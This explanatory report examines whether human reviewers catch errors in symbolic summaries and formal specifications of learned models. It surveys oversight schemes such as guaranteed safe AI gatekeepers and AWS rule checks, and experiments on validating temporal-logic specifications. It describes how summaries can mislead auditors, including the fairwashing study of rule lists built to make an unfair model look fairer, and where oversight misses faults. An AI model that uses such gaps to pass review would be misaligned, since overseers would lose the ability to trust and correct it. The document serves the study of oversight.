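# Do people catch errors in symbolic summaries of learned models?

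## What is a symbolic summary of a learned model, and what counts as catching an error in it?

A symbolic summary of a learned model describes the model's behaviour in a notation with exact rules of meaning, such as a list of if-then rules, an automaton, a grammar or a formula of logic. Researchers write such summaries because the individual numbers in a neural network mean nothing to a reader by themselves. A summary may fit on a page, and anyone who knows the notation can in principle work out which behaviour it permits. In some proposals for overseeing AI systems, a program turns the model into a summary, an engineer or a specialist in the field reads it, and the system goes into service if the reader approves. This protects people only if readers reject summaries that are wrong.

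In the late 1990s, researchers in a field called rule extraction were already approximating neural networks with if-then rules because, as Bewley recounts in *Am I Building a White Box Agent* (2020), opaque networks could not be scrutinized closely enough for safety-critical uses. Language models can now write the summaries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, analyze 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. It could only submit patient data and read the predictions. After a median of 16 minutes, it returned a formula that imitates the model, typically with about 128 terms. Nobody in the study had to read and approve those terms, as a person would under an oversight scheme.

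### One robot in four notations

Take a delivery robot in a warehouse. Its owners want it never to be in the loading bay while a forklift moves, and they want it to reach the dock within 30 steps. Seven moves bring the robot to the edge of the bay, the eighth puts it inside, and twelve more take it to the dock. A warning lamp comes on one step before a forklift moves, goes off when the forklift stops, and never stays on for more than ten steps. Suppose that training has produced a robot that does what its owners want. As a **rule list**, its behaviour might look like this:

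1. If the robot is at the dock, stop.
2. If the next cell is the bay and the lamp is on, wait.
3. Otherwise, move one cell forward.

The reader goes down the list in order, and the first rule that applies determines the robot's action. The last line is the default. The list gives what the robot does at every moment, but the reader has to work out the consequences. For example, the reader has to combine rule 2 with how the lamp works to see that the robot never meets a forklift. They also have to know about the ten-step limit and add it to the twenty moves to see that the robot arrives in time.

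An **automaton** is a machine of states with labelled arrows between them. It reads a run one step at a time, follows the arrow that matches each step's label, and accepts or rejects the run according to the state it ends in. In the robot example, a step is labelled "clash" if the robot is in the bay while a forklift moves, "dock" if the robot is at the dock, and "clear" otherwise. States 0 to 30 count the steps. A clear step leads from each of these states to the next, except in state 30, where it leads to Rejected because time has run out. A dock step leads from any of them to the accepting state, Delivered. A clash leads to Rejected, even after delivery, and a run cannot leave Rejected. The automaton needs 33 states to express two short requirements, and most of those states only count steps.

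A **grammar** generates the permitted sequences. Here they are sequences of actions, with f for a move forward and w for a wait:

- Trip → Approach Pause Crossing
- Approach → seven f
- Pause → nothing, or up to ten w
- Crossing → thirteen f

The reader can replace the name on the left of each line with what is on the right. A regular expression describes the same sequences in one line, `f{7}w{0,10}f{13}`, where the numbers in braces show how many times a letter may repeat. The longest sequence has 30 letters, so the time limit is easy to check. But the sequences include only moves and waits, not the forklift or the lamp, so the reader can't tell from them whether the robot waits at the right moments.

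**Temporal logic** puts conditions on whole runs. A trace is one run, written as a sequence of states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gloss them in plain English. G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that it holds at least once, and X(x) that it holds in the next state. The fourth, x U y, means that y holds at some point and x holds until then. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and conditions on numerical quantities. A learned formula that Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reproduce from the research literature contains the piece G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The robot's two requirements become

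`G ¬(bay ∧ forklift) ∧ F[0,30] dock`

where ¬ stands for "not" and ∧ for "and". It is always the case that the robot is not in the bay with a forklift moving, and at some time from 0 to 30 the robot is at the dock.

Now delete the G:

`¬(bay ∧ forklift) ∧ F[0,30] dock`

This is still a well-formed formula, but a condition with no temporal operator in front of it applies only to the first state of the trace. The robot is in the corridor at time 0, so the safety condition holds whatever happens later. The faulty formula therefore allows the following trace.

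| Time | Robot | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of the corridor | still |
| 1–7 | corridor, up to the edge of the bay | still |
| 8 | loading bay | moving |
| 9–19 | between the bay and the dock | still |
| 20 | dock | still |

The correct formula rules out this trace because of what happens at time 8. In the automaton, the same mistake would mean that only state 0 has a "clash" arrow to Rejected, and every later clash would count as a clear step.

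English speakers hear "The robot is not in the bay with a moving forklift" as a standing rule, supplying the missing "always" without noticing, and the formula looks like a transcription of that sentence. When Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers with some training in LTL to translate English into formulas, the most common error was mishandling "always". Their project grew out of a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

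### Wrong compared with what?

A reader who rejects the faulty formula has found a mismatch between the formula and what the owners want. Checking for such mismatches is validation. Verification instead checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and computers can do much of it by simulation or proof. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from a standard of the engineering body IEEE and calls validation "an inherently human-centered process". Validation requires someone who knows the intent, and if the owners could write that intent down without error, there would be nothing to validate. In the paper's experiment, a specification is invalid if some behaviour satisfies it but violates the intent. The trace above is such a behaviour, so it shows that the formula without its G is invalid.

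Their criterion picks out specifications that are too loose. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) uses a criterion that picks out ones that are too strict. It studies postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a function returns, and counts a postcondition as incorrect if it raises an error on at least one result that the function's description permits. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition can fail on a right answer when the first list contains the same number twice. By this standard, the robot formula without its "always" would count as correct, because it holds on every run the owners would accept. It would be incomplete instead, and participants rated completeness on a separate scale. "Caught an error" thus means different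 things in different experiments, and a good score at spotting conditions that are too strict is weak evidence about spotting ones that are too loose.

The discussion so far has not considered what the robot actually does. If the summary misdescribes the robot's behavior, a reader can judge the summary perfectly and still be misled about the robot.

| Robot | Summary | A perfect reader | Outcome |
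|---|---|---|---|
| safe | faithful | approves | a safe robot goes into service |
| unsafe | faithful, so it permits a clash | rejects | the fault comes to light |
| safe | unfaithful, permits a clash | rejects | a false alarm about the robot |
| unsafe | unfaithful, rules out clashes | approves | an unsafe robot goes into service |

A faithful summary of an unsafe robot conflicts with the intended behavior because the robot does, so a reader who objects to the summary has found a fault in the robot. Editing the summary to remove the conflict would make it useless for finding such faults. Bewley makes this point about summaries that perform better at the task than the model they describe. Better performance is welcome if the summary is meant to replace the model, but if the model stays in use it is "an actively bad result", because it hides the model's limitations.

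The name for agreement between summary and model is fidelity. In its simplest form it is a proportion:

fidelity = (cases in which summary and model give the same output) ÷ (all cases tried)

Accuracy measures how well a summary matches the right answer, rather than the model's output. Wherever the model is wrong, a summary cannot match both.

People can't tell how faithful a summary is to its model just by reading it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fairwashing*. They trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured its unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women it labeled high earners, which was 0.13. They then searched for rule lists that imitate the model but look fairer, and found one that agreed with it on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of only 0.058. An auditor who fully understood that list would believe the model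 was less than half as unfair as it was.

A high fidelity score can hide a serious error because it is an average over the cases someone chose to test. Suppose the robot waits for the lamp in ten of 1,000 logged steps. A rule list without rule 2 has the robot drive on in those ten steps but matches its behavior in the other 990. The list has 99% fidelity, even though it lacks the only rule that keeps the robot away from forklifts. Bewley notes that one can instead compute fidelity over the states that matter most to the question at hand, which gives a different number. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that a summary and a model can also produce the same outputs in different ways. This matters when the robot meets a situation outside the log.

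A summary can sometimes match its model exactly, but it has to be longer to do so. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a neural network into a list of rules that always gives the same output as the network. Keeping only some of the rules makes the list easier to read but less faithful. The formulas in Liu and Yang's study reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the clinical models' outputs, while an analyst's shorter formulas, with 42 terms, reproduced 95.9%. Fidelity is generally tested by computation, as it was here, which leaves the human reader to compare the summary with what was intended.

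### Scoring a reviewer

In experiments on that comparison, people see both right and wrong statements, and researchers record which ones they reject. The hit rate is the share of wrong statements they reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of right statements they reject. Both terms come from signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems in general.

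Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. The usual measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of statement apart combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer rejects wrong and right statements equally often, which is no better than chance.

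Suppose two reviewers, Ada and Ben, each judge 100 wrong formulas and 100 right ones. Ada rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Ben rejects 50 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. Since z(5%) is −1.64, his d′ is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64. They are almost equally good at telling wrong from right, but Ben wants more evidence before he objects, so he accepts half of the wrong formulas, while Ada accepts a fifth. This tendency of Ben's is called acceptance bias. A manager could reduce it by telling him to object more readily, whereas a low d′ calls for better training or a better notation.

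Real reviewers can do much worse than either. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rejected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and 26% of the correct ones, which works out to a d′ of about 0.6. For comparison, *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) reports how well fingerprint examiners and untrained novices judged whether difficult pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the examiners wrongly declared a match for 12% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 52% for the novices. This works out to a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

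Many studies report only overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. This figure misleads when most of the statements are right. Robson and colleagues give the example of a disease that 1% of people have: a doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is 99% accurate and has diagnosed nobody. Put Ada and Ben in front of 100 formulas of which five are wrong. At her usual rates Ada catches four of the five and wrongly rejects 19 of the other 95, for an accuracy of 80%. Ben catches two or three and scores about 93%. A colleague who approves everything unread scores 95%. Accuracy ranks the three in the reverse order of how many errors they catch. (The share of wrong statements also affects how far one can trust an approval.)

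Accuracy also depends on how many answers the experimenter offers. Siu and colleagues asked people whether an STL specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game, and offered three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, and invalid because it allowed a loss. Average accuracy was 45%. Hurley and colleagues later used a similar game but offered only valid and invalid, and accuracy averaged 65%. The two results are closer when compared with chance. Guessing yields 33% with three answers and 50% with two, so the groups scored 12 and 15 points above chance. The three-answer question is also harder, because a reader who correctly rejects a specification can still be marked wrong for choosing the wrong reason.

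Blind guessing may be too low a baseline. Half of the specifications in the three-answer experiment were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" without reading anything could expect to score about 50%, five points more than participants actually scored.

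## Which oversight proposals rely on people reading such summaries?

Several proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on people reading either a symbolic summary of a trained model or a specification of permitted behaviours. When people read a specification, a computer checks the model against it. In both cases, a person does the validation, and no later proof corrects a mistake in it.

### Policies rewritten as trees and programs

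In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Researchers call the result a policy. It usually takes the form of a neural network, and several methods copy the network into something a person can follow. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known one, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of each path:

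1. Run the network, and record the situations it meets and its action in each.
2. Train a tree to give the same actions.
3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead it into situations that the network never met, so record what the network would have done there.
4. Add the new records to the old ones and go back to step 2.

VIPER's training gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

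The tree then runs in place of the network. Anyone who reads the tree is reading the system itself, so differences between the tree and the network cannot mislead them about the system. Bastani and his colleagues chose trees largely because computers can verify them. They proved that their tree never loses at a simplified version of the video game Pong.

Other researchers recommend trees and programs for human readers. Siu and colleagues note that decision trees have a reputation in machine learning as an "intrinsically interpretable" format. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abhinav Verma and colleagues learned short programs for driving a simulated racing car and described them as easier to interpret than neural networks. Neither the VIPER experiments nor the racing experiments had people read the trees or programs to look for faults.

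Such a reader would often have to notice that something is missing. A tree for the warehouse robot might first test whether the robot is carrying a load. The branch for a loaded robot checks the warning lamp before the robot enters the bay, but the branch for an empty robot does not. Each line looks sensible on its own, so the reader can find the fault only by comparing the two branches.

By 2026, learned policies could also be ordinary computer code. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes such policies for operating a computer, with a software verifier that checks certain commands, each accompanied by an explanation in English, before they run. The learned code had so few comments that in one setup 99.9% of these explanations merely restated the command. They gave the verifier no reason to accept steps that seem harmful out of context, such as closing an application because the policy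 is about to edit one of its files directly. A person reviewing the code would face the same difficulty, because it gives the steps without the reasons for them. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, add a comment on the purpose of each step. A script confirmed that the comments had not altered the code, but it did not test whether they were true.

### Formulas learned from demonstrations

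A program can also learn a temporal-logic formula from recorded runs. Given some runs that went well and some that went badly, it might search for a formula that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones, adjusting time limits and numerical thresholds until the formula fits. Engineers can use the formula to describe how a system behaves or to constrain a robot's plans.

The learned formula from which the previous section took its example of STL has three parts:

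- φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

The whole formula is (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where ∨ stands for "or". If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y has to be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y has to fall below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. A reviewer also has to decide whether 3.31 is a real requirement or an accident of the recorded runs, which is harder than translating the formula because it takes knowledge of the machine as well as the notation.

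Demonstrations can also leave out what matters most. Suppose the warehouse robot's owners record 50 good deliveries on a day when the forklift is under repair, and the slowest takes 28 steps. The formula F[0,28] dock fits all 50 runs. The reviewer has to notice that it has no condition about forklifts, because nothing in the recordings required one, and that it sets a deadline of 28 steps, although the owners would accept 30.

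Researchers in this field often call such formulas "human-interpretable" or "transparent". Siu and colleagues infer from the literature that this usually means the numbers in a formula refer to something definite and the formula is not too long. Papers present the formulas with English translations that the researchers wrote by hand, which an operator in the field would not have. Hurley and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that a reader validating a system needs to be able to predict its behaviour. They list six papers that claim to learn interpretable policies with formal methods. All six give evidence that the learning works, but not that people can interpret the result. A wider survey of 25 papers found none that had tested its formulas on readers. Siu and colleagues found one explicit attempt to make learned specifications more readable, by Aasi and colleagues, who shortened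 the formulas but did not test whether this helped anyone.

### Programs extracted from inside a network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a mathematical proof of its safety. They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
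3. Write code that satisfies it.
4. Prove that the code satisfies it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would leave every step except the second to AI. A neural network could make the discovery, and then either a language model could write the code directly, or another AI system could study the network's internal workings (called mechanistic interpretability) and convert what it has learned into code. They expect the conversion to lose little performance. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and ordinary software can run the finished algorithm just as efficiently.

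In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, nobody has to read the code or the proof. A short program can check the proof, and they cite one of only 300 lines. They want to keep the specification "in the hands of humans", with help from AI "to ensure that all desirable properties are fully specified". People therefore have to notice which properties are missing. Tegmark and Omohundro give computer security as an easy case, since a specification need only rule out access without valid credentials. But a computer that admits a thief with a stolen password satisfies that specification, so reviewers would have to decide whether the specification should rule that out too.

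Tegmark's group tried the conversion on small neural networks with a program called MIPS, which turns them into Python code (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Opening the AI black box*). The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy and simplifies its weights in ways that leave its behaviour almost unchanged. It then clusters the internal states and matches each cluster to whole numbers or bits. This yields an automaton, with tables that give the next state and the output. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python template.

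MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last few numbers in a list. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when it had to infer each program from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo could not. MIPS failed when a network's internal states were too noisy to sort into exact values, or when the network stored information in continuous quantities.

Michaud and colleagues describe such programs as "more interpretable, precise, and verifiable" than the networks. Two of their programs show how much this can vary. Both add up the last five numbers in a list. One starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and includes the line

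`next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`

where x is the newest number. The other comes from the same method with the simplification steps included. It has `next_b = a` in the same place, and simply stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both are short programs in the same language, and a reader could approve the second in a minute but would need a page of algebra to approve the first.

Even a clean program can contain a small error that is easy to miss. The program for binary addition carries a 1 to the next column when `b+c+d>1`, where b is the previous carry and c and d are the two digits. If the condition were `b+c+d>0`, the program would keep carrying once it had started, and the sum of 1 and 0 in ten-digit binary would come out as 1,023. The researchers used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, rather than asking readers to look for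 errors like this. They had to do that verification work by hand.

Extracting an entire large model in this way now looks less likely than it did in 2023. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. His team at Anthropic has turned toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his own team's similar turn toward tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A text translation may help an overseer, but English has no exact rules of meaning, so the translation is not a symbolic summary in the sense used here, and a prover cannot check a system against it directly.

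### World models and specifications for human audit

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach that may not need the AI system itself to be readable. They explain that a policy may be harder to read than a description of the world in which it acts, just as a policy that plays chess well is more complex than the rules of chess. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

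The paper ranks different versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. Several of the higher levels assign work to human readers:

| Component | Level | What it consists of | What people would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 3 of 5 | causal models with probabilities, possibly generated by machine learning | the whole model, which domain experts audit |
| Specification | 5 of 7 | many parts that AI has written | every part |
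| Verifier | 9 of 10 | a proof or a reliable bound on the probability of failure | for a proof, only the program that checks it |
| Verifier | 10 of 10 | a proof or bound with a short enough proof for people to follow | the proof itself |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people who trust a few hundred lines of checking code can trust a proof without reading it. The world model and the specification can't be checked this way, and an error in either can leave the proof valid and the system dangerous. For example, the warehouse robot's world model might include the rule that the lamp always comes on one step before a forklift moves. A proof that the robot never meets a forklift can depend on that rule, in which case it doesn't cover what happens when the bulb fails. To catch the error, an auditor has to notice that the model leaves out bulb failures.

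The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 97% for a 30-step delivery and about 37% for 1,000 steps. The formula is useful only if someone can estimate ε, and an auditor who overlooks the broken bulb will underestimate it.

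Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that world models may be "interpretable by default" if language models trained on human code write them as programs. They also see a possible conflict between readability and accuracy, because an accurate model of human behaviour may be too complicated to understand. One remedy is to list everything a person might do without predicting which it will be. A model of the forklift driver could allow the driver to set off or stop at any moment. The verifier would then have to show that the robot is safe in every case.

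They also argue that specifications would make democratic oversight easier, because outside observers and regulators could audit and discuss them. The work is a position paper and includes no experiments with people. It proposes aids for reviewers, such as AI systems that criticise a specification or produce cases in which two candidate specifications differ.

Dalrymple went on to lead the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) described a plan for AI and human experts to build together a "gatekeeper" to control the risks of other AI systems. The gatekeeper would consist of a formal world model, safety specifications and several machine-learning components. In November 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded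 AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification.

The current plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), is by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has made cybersecurity the first field of application. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. Ammann expects AI to take over much of that work, so that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people would have to audit carefully. She wants tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If these tools work, a small team could reliably "steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

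Ammann presents this as a goal, and she lists how people can effectively review formal documents as one of the questions the programme has to answer. Her plan is therefore more cautious about human readers than most of the literature on learned formulas. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she reports no trials with reviewers so far.

### Company rules turned into logic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells a service that depends on such reviews. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, tests a chatbot's answers against a company's own rules. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the service translates it into logical rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to review these rules and try them on test questions before putting them into use. When the chatbot answers a question, language models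 translate the exchange into logic and a solver compares it with the rules. The service reports the result but does not itself block the answer.

The rules are formal specifications, and here is one from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

A rule might make full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have been with the company for more than 12 months. If the handbook requires "at least 12 months", the rule is wrong for someone who has worked there exactly 12 months, and the reviewer has to notice that `>` should be `>=`.

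A more serious error is harder to see. Suppose the handbook grants leave only to full-time staff with enough service, but the rule makes those staff eligible without excluding anyone else. If the chatbot tells a part-time employee that they are eligible, the solver returns "satisfiable" because this could be true or false under the rules, although the handbook makes the answer wrong. To return "invalid", the solver needs another rule stating that nobody else is eligible. A reader who knows the handbook may read the missing "only" into the rule and approve it.

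AWS names human-resources staff and operational managers as the intended users. They receive what the company calls a fidelity report, which breaks the source document into numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. The report also scores the rules from 0 to 1 on how much of the document they cover and how accurately they represent it. Fidelity here means agreement between the rules and a document, not between a summary and a model. According to AWS, the report should let non-technical experts validate the rules "without needing to understand formal logic".

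The links help a reader find the right sentence in the handbook, but the reader still has to understand the rule to see that it differs from the sentence. AWS's documentation gives no figures on how often its intended readers manage this. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models. That figure is about the chatbot's answers and doesn't measure how well people review the rules.

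The service has since begun to do some of the correcting itself. With the update described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), customers can write tests in ordinary language and let the system work out how to change the rules so that the tests pass. An expert can then describe cases instead of reading logic. But rules that pass the tests may still be wrong about cases that nobody thought to include. If no test involves a part-time employee, the missing "only" can go uncorrected.

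Research systems divide the work in much the same way. In *interwhen* (2026), language models turn written policies into checks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The process needs people "only to ensure" that the resulting specification matches the written policy and that its rules do not conflict, but those two checks are the entire task of validation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), from November, checks whether an AI agent's next use of a tool is permissible under "a reviewed policy", so its guarantee begins only after the review.

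In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) describe a system that uses automata and a language model to summarise which requests a cloud-access policy allows. When they tested it on people, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

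## Can people tell whether a temporal-logic specification allows failure?

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested this, one published by Siu and colleagues in 2023 and the other by Hurley and colleagues in 2024. In both, participants saw a starting position in a simple grid game and a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether a robot that obeys the specification is certain to win. In the second experiment, some participants also had to support their answers with examples. Reviewers in oversight schemes face a similar question, usually about a far more complicated system.

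### Looking for a losing run

The following case is invented, but it uses the rules and wording of the second experiment. The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of a red player, who stands still. Suppose the robot can move one square up, down, left or right in each step, or stay where it is. The robot starts at S, the goal is at G and the red player is at R.

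```
Y=6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
Y=5   .  .  .  !  !  !  .  .  .
Y=4   S  .  .  x  R  x  .  .  G
Y=3   .  .  .  x  x  x  .  .  .
X=    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

The specification has two lines:

`EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 8 AND Y = 4)`
`AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (X < 3 OR X > 5 OR Y > 4)`

The first line requires the robot to reach the goal in time. The second requires it to stay above row 4 while it is in columns 3 to 5, so it has to pass above the red player. A reader might try a run that goes two squares up, eight right and two down. This run takes 12 steps and satisfies both lines, and the robot wins.

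This run shows that the robot can win. To find out whether it always wins, the reader has to look for a loss:

1. List the ways to lose. The robot can arrive late or come too close to the red player.
2. Check for lateness. Every run that satisfies the first line reaches the goal by time 30, so no permitted run is late.
3. Find the squares that are too close. They are the nine squares in columns 3 to 5 and rows 3 to 5.
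4. Cross off the ones that the second line forbids. That removes the six squares in rows 3 and 4, but the three marked with an exclamation mark remain.
5. Look for a permitted run through one of those three. One square up, eight to the right and one down reaches the goal in 10 steps. At time 5 the robot is directly above the red player, so it loses.

The specification is therefore invalid, and changing `Y > 4` to `Y > 5` repairs it. One losing run was enough to show this, but no number of winning runs could have shown that the specification was valid. Thirty steps with five choices each make about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences of moves. The specification and the edges of the grid rule out most of these, but far too many remain to try one by one, so a reader has to reason about groups of runs, as in steps 2 to 4.

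A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. If the repaired version had a deadline of 11 steps, no run would meet it, because the detour through row 6 takes at least 12. In the first experiment, participants could choose impossible to satisfy as a separate answer.

### The first experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public. The researchers also wrote to groups working on formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants learned the notation and a game in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. After answering practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer got a $25 bonus.

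On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. The paper reports both gaps as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The values were 0.82 for the valid specifications and −1.12 for the ones that allowed a loss, and by convention 0.8 or more in either direction counts as large.

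These figures can't be converted into a hit rate, since some participants may have rejected a faulty specification because they thought no plan could satisfy it, and the scoring counted that as an error. Even so, Siu and colleagues see an acceptance bias in the results, similar to one psychologists have found in other reasoning tasks. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented case, such a reader would find the 12-step route and approve the specification. This explanation is a conjecture, because the answers alone aren't enough to tell how people searched.

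The researchers showed specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Since the English version had no symbols to misread, unfamiliar notation can't have been the only source of people's trouble. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. Some found the tree the easiest format, and others found it the hardest. Since these preferences didn't match the scores, asking reviewers which notation they like is a poor way to choose one.

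Complexity had no significant effect either, whether measured by the number of symbols or by how deeply the conditions were nested. People tended to make slightly more errors on more complex specifications, but the range was narrow, from 17 to 49 symbols and from two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The result therefore provides little evidence about specifications that run to several pages.

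People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants rated their own familiarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers lowered the rating when someone's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After these adjustments, 13 people had a rating of 4 or 5, and their scores varied considerably.

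The 13 experts were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 people were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. If professional reviewers are similar, an organisation can't use their confidence to decide which approvals need a second look, though 13 people are too few to establish this. Siu and colleagues also note that people who work in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand, so the task was partly new to the experts too. They suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people learn to look for broken rules, might be more useful than training in logic.

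They also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had some training in LTL. In part of that study, participants judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. This is much easier than searching for a bad trace, because the reader only has to follow a single run from beginning to end. Accuracy was higher, as one would expect, since there were also only two possible answers. But participants still did worse on traces that broke the formula, and in one of the three groups their accuracy on these traces was not significantly better than chance.

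### Making readers construct runs

Hurley and colleagues tried a remedy from education research called active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 adults, again mainly from the public, and gave each of them ten cases to judge valid or invalid. One group only read and answered. Two others first had to draw runs on the grid. They needed three winning runs that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

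| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs, unchecked | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, checked by a program | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent on the task. Each group had only about 15 people, though. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of drawing checked runs, from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 17. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single session of this practice doesn't make novices reliable reviewers, but it can't exclude a moderate benefit.

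The accuracy figures also leave out eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up, which in the reading group meant averaging less than a minute per question. Excluding them makes sense in a test of a teaching method. But an oversight scheme has to account for reviewers who skim, so its average accuracy could be lower.

In the unchecked group, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the specification, although the instructions asked for runs that satisfied it and such runs always existed. Some missed a time limit by one step. Others ignored part of the specification or were too short to mean anything. In the checked group, the program rejected 108 of 506 runs. Many participants were therefore unsure what the specification permitted, even for a single run they had drawn themselves.

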